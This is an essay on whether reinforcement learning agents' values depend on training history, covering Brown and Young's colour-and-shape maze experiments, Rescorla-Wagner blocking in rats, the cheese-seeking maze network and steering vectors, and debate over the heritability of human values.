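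This supports a modest form of architecture independence, in which suitable earlier training can give different architectures similar biases. It also fits the idea that a network's past matters, since earlier training produced those starting weights. But thesis 6 predicts that different architectures will become similar when trained on the same data in the same order, whereas the experimenters searched for starting weights that suited each architecture. The architectures that did well without meta-learning also tended to benefit more from it, and all four generalised poorly to problems very different from those they had trained on. The experiment measured performance, which can be equal in two agents with different values.

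### A design with two cues

A decisive experiment needs at least two goals that earn full reward throughout training. If one of the goals failed to earn full reward on some training levels, both accounts would predict that it disappears, and the order of training would have little effect on which goal the agent learned.

Suppose an agent always earns its reward by touching a yellow coin. In A levels the coin is bright but half hidden, so its colour is easier to recognise than its shape. In B levels the light is dim, so its shape is easier to recognise. The agent can succeed on every level by following either cue. After training, the experimenter offers the agent a yellow cube and a grey coin, and rewards neither choice. Suppose also that the prior favours colour over shape by 60 to 40.

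The table compares the prior account with two versions of the history account. Order matters in the stronger version but not in the milder one, which is closer to Pope's stated view.

| Training | Fixed prior | Early learning constrains later learning | Only the total content matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60% choose colour | Most choose colour | A mixture of colour and shape |
| B, then A | 60% choose colour | Most choose shape | The same mixture |
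| A and B mixed | 60% choose colour | Most choose whichever cue is easier to learn overall | The same mixture |
| B alone | 60% choose colour | Most choose shape | Most choose shape |
| A, then a very long period of B | 60% choose colour | Most still choose colour | Choices shift towards shape |

The most informative comparison is between agents trained on A then B and agents trained on B then A, because both train on the same levels in a different order. Training on B alone shows whether the A levels had any influence. The long final stage tests whether an early preference survives. Without it, a defender of the prior account could say that training had stopped too soon.

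The order might also have the opposite effect. Networks often forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones, so an agent might choose shape after training on A then B, and colour after B then A. That would count against a fixed prior, but also against the stronger history account, because the most recent training would be determining the agent's goal.

An experimenter would need about 30 agents per design for a four-in-five chance of telling a 90% preference for colour from a 60% one. In work on large models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, of 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The designs should also use equal numbers of updates, apart from the deliberately long one,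 because some apparent effects of training settings on generalisation turned out to be effects of training time.

A null result would need more care than a positive one. Robert Kirk, another commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, pointed out that low path dependence is very hard to prove, because two models would have to behave almost identically on nearly every input. One clear difference is enough to show that a process is path dependent. If colour and shape came out at 60 to 40 in every design, the agents could still differ in untested situations. Kirk also expected some training processes to be highly path dependent and others not, so the result for one game would not settle the question for language models.

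### Changed data and redefined priors

An experiment on early rewards can easily confuse the timing of the rewards with their content. Suppose developers start with some levels that reward the agent for touching grey coins and not yellow cubes, then continue with ordinary A and B levels. The agent might still choose shape at the end because early reward had a lasting effect, or because the unusual levels rule out the colour goal. The prior account's formula includes that evidence whenever it occurs. The experimenter therefore needs another group of agents that meet the same unusual levels at the end. Only a difference between the groups would show that the timing mattered.

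Training agents on the same levels in different orders doesn't fully control for experience if the agents produce their own data, because the order can change what experience they collect. An experimenter could remove this difference by training networks on the same fixed recordings of play in each order. If the order effect then vanished, it must have come from the agents' choices about what to try. That would still be an effect of history, perhaps an important one, but the prior account allows for it.

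It is also possible to protect the prior account from any result by changing what "prior" means. Let P_A(f) be the probability of finding network f after training on A. One can treat this as a new prior and write

P(f | A, then B) = P_A(f) / (sum of P_A(g) over every g that fits B), if f fits B

If P_A is the original prior minus only the networks that fail A, the formula gives the same answer for both orders. But if P_A includes every tendency that training on A happened to leave in the network, the formula can give a different answer for each order, and the prior account no longer conflicts with the history account. One could reinterpret the L1 experiment in the same way, by saying that the first 100 steps merely gave the network unusual starting weights.

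A fair test of the prior account therefore has to specify the prior before either stage and use the same one for both orders. Shard theorists could also fit their explanation to the result, since anyone who searches an agent's history after seeing its goal is likely to find something that accompanied that goal. In the coin experiment, they would have to predict before the first run whether each order will produce agents that choose colour or agents that choose shape.

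## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the order of training

Brown and Young have come closest to running the coin experiment. They trained simple agents to pursue two goals one after the other, sometimes in both orders, and then observed which objects the agents went for in mazes that differed from the training mazes. They also built a model that predicts these choices from an agent's training alone.

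### One goal at a time

In each episode, the agent had to find a single object, such as a red cross, in a new randomly generated maze of eight by eight squares. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which gives 12 possible goals.

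Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel of the image, so the results would mostly have repeated those for red. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

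Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no goal had ever had, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

Training without distractors had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, where a larger gap between two scores means the agent chooses the higher-scored object more often. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, which Brown and Young call values.

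These are values only in a minimal sense. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a similar maze to find out why such agents seem to prefer colour to shape. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent that "values red" may just have a habit of looking for its goal in a certain way. Such a habit could still count as a very basic shard, but it is much simpler than a value like caring about friendship.

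### What the first goal left behind

Brown and Young's first finding is that early values persist. An agent that learned to pursue blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. On average, two-stage agents preferred a feature of their first goal much more strongly than did agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

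The second finding concerns goals that share a feature. An agent that already pursued red objects of another shape was then trained on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger and inhibited it from learning to value crosses, so it valued them much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

This implies that order should matter when two goals share a feature, and the third finding is that it does. Reversing the two stages could then significantly change an agent's final values. For example, crosses often counted for much less if they had appeared only in the second goal. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

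Brown and Young show the sizes of these effects only in bar charts, without stating the numbers. They also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this, because each feature appears in many agents. That helps with averages, but a difference between any two agents could still be due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's preferences could change when they repeated the same training with a different seed.

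The 96 two-stage agents are also not fully independent, because they all descend from 12 first-stage agents. If the agent trained on red diamonds developed an unusual preference, all eight of its copies started the second stage with it. The evidence on order comes from only 28 pairs of agents that trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. In 16 of these pairs the goals share a colour or a shape, and in six of those the shared feature is black, which is the colour of the maze walls and had the least influence on the agents' choices. The goals in the other 12 pairs share neither, and with only one seed each, a modest effect of order could easily go undetected in those pairs.

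### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young call their model latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests. The value of an object, v, is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent reaches a goal rather than nothing is

p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers to increase p, with a bonus for keeping some randomness in the agent's choices. If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, each update is

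Δw = (1 − τv) · p · (1 − p) · φ

Here w is the list of ten numbers, and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The constant τ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The factor p · (1 − p) is the same one that slowed the model's switch from line A to line B. The factor 1 − τv acts as the error and reaches zero when the goal's value, v, is 1/τ.

Each update changes only the weights on the current goal's features, all by the same amount, and training stops changing them once they sum to 1/τ. All the sets of weights that give the goal this total form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training moves the weights straight to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. A second stage of training then projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal.

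A small example, which is not Brown and Young's, shows how this produces their findings. Suppose three features, red, cross and diamond, start with weights of zero, and each stage moves the agent to the nearest weights that give the current goal a total of 1. Training on red crosses raises red and cross to 1/2 each. A red diamond then totals only 1/2, so training on red diamonds next adds the missing 1/2, split equally between red and diamond.

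| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Endless alternation, starting with either | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the weight on cross stays at 1/2 because the second stage doesn't change it. Red rises to 3/4. Diamond reaches only 1/4, half of what it would have reached from training on red diamonds alone, because red already supplied part of the total. Reversing the order swaps the final weights of cross and diamond. If the two goals had been a red cross and a blue diamond, the stages would have raised different weights, and all four would have ended at 1/2 in either order.

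The last row gives the opposite result from the two above it. If the agent returns to red crosses, it now values them at 5/4, so training lowers red and cross slightly. The next stage raises red and diamond again, and so on. Cross keeps a small lead if it came first, but the lead halves with every stage, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so ten stages shrink it to about a thousandth of its size. The same simple model can therefore produce an agent whose values depend on its history or, if training returns to the same goals often enough, one whose values do not depend on which goal came first.

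Alternation does not erase every effect of earlier training, though. Suppose earlier training had given the agent the weights (0, 1, 1), so that it valued crosses and diamonds but not red. Both goals would already have the required total, so no amount of alternation would teach it to value red. In this model, endless repetition removes the order effect but leaves an early-intervention effect, because repetition changes the weights only when a repeated goal has the wrong total, and both goals have the right total whether the agent values red or both shapes.

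The full model also has a saliency matrix, a table of fitted numbers that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. In the fitted model, the cross shape is nearly six times as strong as black and about twice as strong as red. This explains why an agent trained only on red crosses mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red things.

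With the fitted numbers, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses will choose a diamond over a cross of the same colour about 61% of the time, and about 27% of the time if the stages are reversed. For red crosses and black diamonds, which share neither colour nor shape, the corresponding figures are 49% and 53%. These are predictions, not measured choices, but they match the pattern that Brown and Young describe.

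### How fast repetition erases the order

Theorists have studied the same process in continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks without keeping the earlier data. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed linear models with more weights than they need. They connected this kind of learning to methods of solving equations by repeated projection. Their main result limits how much the model forgets, meaning how large its errors on earlier tasks can be. If T tasks with d weights recur in a fixed cycle for k steps, the forgetting is at most

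T² · min(1/√k, d/k)

So errors on the old tasks are guaranteed to shrink at a known rate, but the weights can converge arbitrarily slowly to the solution that joint training on all the tasks would give.

The difference matters for values because an agent can do well on every training task long before its preferences stop depending on the order of the tasks. Suppose two goals have ten features each and share nine. After training on the first goal, the second already has 9/10 of the value it needs, so the agent performs well on both almost immediately. But each further stage removes only a tenth of the first goal's lead. After ten more stages, about 35% of the lead remains, compared with 0.1% when the goals share one feature out of two. The lead was small to begin with, but a developer who watched only training performance would never notice it.

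Evron and colleagues also showed that the factor T² disappears if the tasks come in random order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) tightens the existing limit for random order and proves that learning one task in such a linear model is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified objective. A long random sequence of tasks therefore behaves like ordinary training on shuffled data, where order matters little. Order can still matter a good deal when a sequence runs only once. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) finds, in another linear model, that when tasks are similar on average, the best order starts with the least typical task and ends with the most typical.

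All these results concern linear models that learn from fixed answers. They apply to Brown and Young's model because it is linear, but a real agent collects its own data and can form new features as it learns. Brown and Young's agents went through two stages at most, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether real agents would converge as the model does.

### Blocking in animals

Brown and Young took their idea from a much older theory of animal learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. It concerns Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light predicts an event such as food or a shock. If V is how strongly the animal expects the event, given all the signals present, the strength of signal i changes by

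ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − V)

Here λ is the strength the event can support, α_i is how noticeable the signal is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the event. The animal learns from surprise, and signals that appear together share a single error. Brown and Young's update has the same form, with 1/τ in place of λ and an extra factor of p · (1 − p) that changes only the speed of learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes applications of the rule to subjects as different as social psychology and human category learning.

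The rule accounts for an effect of order that the psychologist Leon Kamin had found in rats a few years earlier. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes experiments in which hungry rats pressed a bar for food. From time to time a signal came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. As the rats learned that the signal ended with a shock, they pressed less while it was on. Kamin measured this with a ratio that is 0.50 if the signal has no effect on pressing and 0 if the rat stops altogether.

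One group of rats had eight trials with a light and a noise together. When Kamin later tested the light alone, their ratio was 0.05, so they had clearly learned about the light. A second group had 16 trials with only the noise before the same eight trials with both. Its ratio for the light was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 for rats that had never been shocked after the light. Kamin called this blocking, because learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

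Another group had the same trials as the blocked rats in the opposite order, first the light and noise together and then the noise alone. Its ratio was 0.25, so these rats had learned something about the light. Kamin attributed the gap between 0.25 and 0.05 to the four days that passed before this group's test. Despite the delay, these rats responded to the light much more than the blocked rats did.

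With λ set to 1 and equally noticeable signals, the Rescorla-Wagner rule reproduces the pattern. If the noise is trained first, its strength rises to 1. It then fully predicts the shock when the light is added, so the light's strength stays at 0. If the noise and light are trained together first, each reaches 1/2, and later trials with the noise alone raise its strength to 1 without affecting the light. This is an extreme case of the inhibition in Brown and Young's mazes, where diamond still gained something because red supplied only half of what the second goal needed.

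Kamin found that blocking remained total even after many more trials with both signals together, which fits the rule because further trials bring no new surprise. However, the rule predicts that if the experimenter kept switching between the two kinds of trial, the light would end up at 0 whichever kind came first.

He also tried to undo the blocking by extinguishing the rats' response to the noise, which meant presenting it without a shock until they stopped reacting. When he did this before the trials with both signals, the rats learned about the light normally. When he did it only after those trials, the rats still did not respond to the light. By analogy, removing an unwanted early preference at the end of training would not give an agent the preference that the early one had kept it from learning.

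Later work has made blocking look less universal. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies to a group that had failed to reproduce blocking in 15 experiments, and attributes the failures to methodological choices such as how noticeable the signals were. According to *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, another critic of the failed replications pointed out that three newer theories predict little or no blocking between signals that are similar or reach the same sense. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found that blocking is robust in mice, but that a visual signal needs prolonged training before it can block another, even after the animals' response to it has stopped increasing. Under the simple rule, a signal should block as soon as it reaches full strength.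 This finding also suggests that Brown and Young might have found stronger or weaker inhibition if they had varied the length of the first stage.

Blocking can even make a learner rely on a less noticeable signal because it learned that signal first. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree in a season when the tree has no smell. When the tree later has a strong smell, the squirrel still relies on the shape and learns little about the smell. Similarly, Brown and Young's fitted model predicts that an agent that learned red diamonds first will slightly prefer diamonds even after training on red crosses, although the cross is the easiest shape to learn.

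### How much the order explains

Brown and Young tested their model against simpler versions of it. One treated the two stages as simultaneous, and another left out the first stage. They measured error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Version of the model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Clear preferences predicted correctly |
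|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| First stage ignored | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | |

Without information about the first stage, the model correctly predicts about ten percentage points fewer of the clear preferences. This rules out the simple view that an agent wants whatever it trained on last. But information about which stage came first adds less than one percentage point. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation.

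An agent's preferences depended strongly on the content of its training and weakly on the order, which is closer to Pope's milder history account than to thesis 6.

The comparison on all agents probably understates the effect of order, because it includes single-stage agents, which have no order, and many agents whose two goals had nothing in common. The third column shows a harder test, in which Brown and Young fitted the model only to one-stage agents and used it to predict the two-stage ones. Taking order into account then reduced the error about a quarter as much as taking the first stage into account at all, which is still the smaller effect but no longer negligible.

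The results are also evidence, though not decisive, against a prior fixed in advance, because order seems to have changed the agents' preferences in pairs that shared a feature. A defender could reply that the two orders gave the agents different data, or that 3 million steps were too few. Brown and Young acknowledge the second possibility, noting that much longer training might make early values less important.

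Their own model predicts otherwise, at least without distractors. Once the second goal reaches its target value, the updates are zero, so another 100 million steps would leave the first goal's features unchanged. A longer second stage would therefore test the model as well as the agents.

### Values that nothing opposed

Early values can persist because they withstand later training or because later training never opposes them. For the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, the second stage never opposed the early values. An agent that had learned to pursue blue diamonds met only red crosses in that stage, so its preference for blue diamonds never reduced its reward. Weight decay might have eroded the old preferences, but it is not among the training settings that Brown and Young list.

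The persistence is still informative, because 3 million steps of unrelated training could have overwritten the old preference by accident. But shard theory needs more than persistence through unrelated training, because the diamond shard in Turner's plan has to survive years of training in which other motives might earn slightly more reward.

A distractor can supply the missing opposition. If the maze contains a red cross that earns nothing as well as the red diamond that is now the goal, an agent that still goes for crosses loses reward. In Brown and Young's model, the update then points in the direction

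(1 − p_goal) · φ_goal − p_distractor · φ_distractor

where p_goal and p_distractor are the probabilities that the agent reaches each object. The second term lowers the features of the distractor in proportion to how often the agent still chooses it.

The agent in the earlier illustration, trained only on red crosses, has the weights (1/2, 1/2, 0). In a maze with both objects, it goes for the red cross just over half the time and the red diamond 31% of the time. The first update raises the diamond weight by 0.69 units, raises the red weight by 0.19 and lowers the cross weight by 0.51. If training continues until the agent reaches the red diamond 73% of the time, the rate that a total weight of 1 gives without a distractor, the cross weight ends at about −0.3. Without the distractor, it would have stayed at 1/2. So the model that explains why early values persist also predicts that they can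 turn into aversions once they start to reduce the agent's reward.

Brown and Young's 190 agents with distractors do not settle whether this happens. A model fitted only to the agents without distractors predicted these 190 nearly as well as the agents it was fitted to, with an error of 0.154. The version that ignored the first stage of training had an error of 0.190, so early training still had some effect. But these errors are averages over many combinations of goals and distractors. Brown and Young plotted each agent's preferences but did not separately analyse the cases where an old goal returned as a distractor, which are the ones that would test survival.

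*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives some idea of what opposition can do, though in different agents. In one of its tasks, a mouse has to reach some cheese but can learn to head for the corner instead. The researchers varied the method of selecting training levels and the share of levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner. They also scored the agents on a reward for reaching the corner, which they never used in training. These scores suggested that agents that failed to reach the cheese were still skilled enough to pursue the corner. Under other combinations of method and share, agents performed well on the distinguishing levels, which the researchers count as preventing goal misgeneralization.

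That study varied the mixture of levels but not their order, so it shows that the right levels can keep a proxy goal from dominating, but not whether they can remove one that already does. Brown and Young have published their code, so an experiment that varies the order would be fairly easy to run. One group of agents would train on one goal and then on a second, with the first as a distractor. Another group would train on a random mixture of both stages. The experiment would need several seeds per group and second stages of different lengths. If the two groups still differed after the longest second stage, early learning would have survived training that penalised it.

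## What maze-solving networks and human development show

Brown and Young varied the order of an agent's goals, but shard theorists have relied more on evidence from a maze-solving network and from human development. To support a claim about order, that evidence would also have to come from comparisons between learners that differed only in their histories.

### A mouse that goes for cheese or the corner

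In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always at or near the top-right corner. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, examined one of these agents. Its network has 3.5 million weights and was trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The agent earned a reward of 10 whenever it reached the cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five squares at the top right. The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at 5,239 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the top-right corner, so that the agent had to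 choose between them. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

The researchers tried to predict these choices from the layout of each maze. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was closer to the corner or to the square where the paths split, with the distance to that square measured both in steps and in a straight line that ignored the walls.

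The effect of straight-line distance is the most interesting for shard theory. If an agent only wants to reach its cheese soon, the number of steps to the cheese should matter, and nearby cheese behind a wall that forces a long detour should be as unattractive as distant cheese. Mini and colleagues took the effect as a sign that the sight of nearby cheese triggers cheese-seeking. But the effect is small. Accuracy fell only to 81.7% when they left out straight-line distance, compared with 75.9% when they left out the distance from the cheese to the corner. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy.

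Turner and Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, linked the pattern to the agent's training. When training had rewarded a move towards the cheese, the cheese had nearly always been close to both the agent and the corner. The agent now seeks cheese most reliably under those same conditions, as one would expect of a shard. Turner and Grietzer acknowledged that a cleverly specified single goal might also explain the behaviour. For example, the agent might value every moment spent near the corner and also value the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

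### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

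A second test gave a weaker result. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, the swap changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and by 0.88% when they matched. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The position of the cheese therefore mattered only in the cheese-tracking channels, but those channels also seem to carry other information.

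When the researchers changed one number out of 32,768, setting a single point in channel 55 to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to send the agent to places far from its usual route to the corner. They scored each target by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent gave to each correct step along the direct path. In 13 by 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Over a ten-step path, those averages correspond to about a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

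The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference, the "cheese vector." Subtracting this vector from the network's activity as the agent moved made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner had an effect when added but not when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two motives are at least partly separate.

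A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to get cheese when it might only record where the agent believes the cheese is. The objection is a good one, because two results fit a change in what the agent sees better than a change in what it wants. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The experiments show that the network contains a usable representation of the cheese's location, but the evidence that it has several context-dependent motives comes mostly from its behaviour.

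### Different regions, one order

The comparison of networks trained with different cheese regions comes closest to varying the agent's history. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, confining the cheese to one square for the first, a two-by-two block for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. They found that networks trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

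Mini and colleagues repeated their statistical analysis on the networks trained with regions from three by three to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13 networks, the agent was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the top-right corner or more steps away. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected effect in nine of the networks, no effect in three and a slight opposite effect in one. The two networks with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right block.

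These networks trained on different mixtures of mazes, but each kept the same mixture from start to finish, so comparing them can't show whether order matters. As with the coin in CoinRun, the history account and the prior account both predict that more varied positions will produce fewer agents that head for the corner. Each region also had only one network, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Langosco's group reported consistent behaviour across random seeds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not.

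Researchers could use the same mazes to test the effect of training order. They could train one group of agents with cheese in the 15-by-15 region and then in the five-by-five region, and another group the other way round. Later training would never penalise the first group for having learned to look for cheese everywhere, but it would often penalise the second for having learned to head for the corner.

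### Whether a stronger algorithm would find the cheese

In a discussion of the maze statistics, a commenter suggested that the agent had mixed motives only because its learning algorithm was weak, and proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to train a policy, but does not search through possible plans when it acts. The commenter gave a 50% chance that this agent would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

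Turner agreed that DreamerV3 would learn faster. He said he would be somewhat surprised if it found the cheese more than 90% of the time and very surprised if it did so more than 99% of the time. He denied that the original network was too weak, since it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Another commenter thought the simplicity of the task was a more likely cause than the size of the network.

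The commenter also predicted that a small change to the training mazes, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that almost always went to the cheese. Turner expected many small changes to make little difference, and noted that even the agent trained with the 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner. But he thought scattering the same number of cheese positions across the whole maze might produce something closer to a general desire for cheese.

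They exchanged these predictions without running the experiment. A DreamerV3 agent that always found the cheese would be evidence against the idea that capable agents typically have mixed motives. It would not show that history is unimportant, because training rewarded finding cheese as well as going to the corner. An agent with mixed motives would not show that order matters, either. Either result would mainly show how much the learning algorithm affects generalisation when the training mazes stay the same.

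### Later work on what agents represent

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the usual block, but often leads to the top-right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. An experimenter who trained the network in stages could watch these channels to see when the mistake first appears and whether later training removes it.

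Researchers have since found more elaborate structures in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that an agent with no built-in planning procedure still forms plans internally and acts on them. Changing a plan inside the network changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared in training at the same time as an ability to benefit from extra computing time. Turner had thought that search would be very awkward for a standard convolutional network to represent. The Sokoban agent is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step of computation to the next, so the result is consistent with his view. But it shows that reward alone can produce an agent with more foresight than a set of reflexes.

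*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives a reason for caution about inferring motives from a network's activity, because a network can contain information about a goal that has little influence on what it does. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network, and then used them to edit the network. A probe for the agent's next directions scored 72.3% for prediction, but editing with it changed the agent's action as intended in only about 7% of cases, or 21% on a more generous measure. Editing with the probe for the directions of the boxes had a strong effect.

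Researchers have applied the methods to other agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a small agent that has to discover which shapes belong in which buckets. The agent tries a bucket and switches if the feedback is bad, and the researchers found internal features that match steps of this strategy. In *RoboIRS* (2026), researchers steer robots by finding the direction that separates a network's activity in successful attempts from its activity in failures, then adding that direction to the network's activity while the robot acts. These methods could make shards easier to identify, but so far researchers have mostly used them to explain or steer a particular agent rather than to compare agents that had the same experiences in different orders.

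### Why shard theorists study people

Shard theorists hold that people form most of their values within their own lifetimes, starting from a few crude rewards such as the taste of sugar. Pope and Turner argue, for example, that the genome cannot contain instructions to connect the concept of death to fear, because people learn that concept and nobody can say in advance which neurons will represent it. But genes can make falling or being hurt unpleasant, and a fear of death can then develop from these negative rewards and whatever the person learns.

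Supporters of shard theory often point out that a person has roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genes cannot list the strength of each connection. But as one participant in the debate noted, a short program can produce a very large output, so a small genome could still specify a complicated brain if the brain had enough regularity.

Pope told Filan on AXRP that understanding how values form would help developers even if it only clarified what they wanted an AI to value. More ambitiously, he wants developers to reproduce the process that gives rise to values in people, because he thinks they don't know everything they need to copy. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more accurately, but a painted copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, which the copyist may not have known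 were important.

The comparison with humans only works if brains and language models learn in similar enough ways. Pope pointed out that both learn mainly by prediction and less from reward. He also mentioned that the brain receives rewards throughout childhood, whereas developers usually reward a language model only after it has finished most of its learning. On the stronger version of the claim that history fixes values, that difference in order could matter a great deal.

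### Miller's objection from behaviour genetics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49%. The family that people grew up in typically had a negligible effect. Heritability was about 40% for political values and the main personality traits.

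Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version,

heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × r_fraternal − r_identical

everything else = 1 − r_identical

where r is the correlation between twins who grew up together. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 50% and the shared environment contributes nothing. The remaining 50% comes from experiences that the twins did not share, from chance, and from errors of measurement.

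Identical twins reared apart offer a more direct check, because they share their genes but not a home. Comparing them is the closest human research comes to varying a person's history while holding the rest fixed. In the Minnesota study that Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported in 1990, such twins were about as similar in personality and social attitudes as identical twins who had grown up together. However, the researchers did not assign the twins' histories, and the twins' homes probably had a good deal in common. The study also could not separate the effects of the order of the twins' experiences from the effects of their content.

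Miller thought the change in heritability with age was another problem for shard theory. If genes only set up some crude rewards and experience did the rest, he reasoned, heritability should fall as people grow up, but for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also rejected the argument about death. Evolution keeps the genes that happen to build better brains, he wrote, so it never has to find a concept in a finished brain. He thought the argument he was rejecting would also imply that genes cannot build a heart or a spine.

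### How genes can act through experience

The shard theorists replied that Miller had misunderstood their claim. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope said he expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He described shard theory as mainly a claim about how genes affect values, and said it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner agreed that evolution could favour people who avoid death, and denied only that genes could directly specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death.

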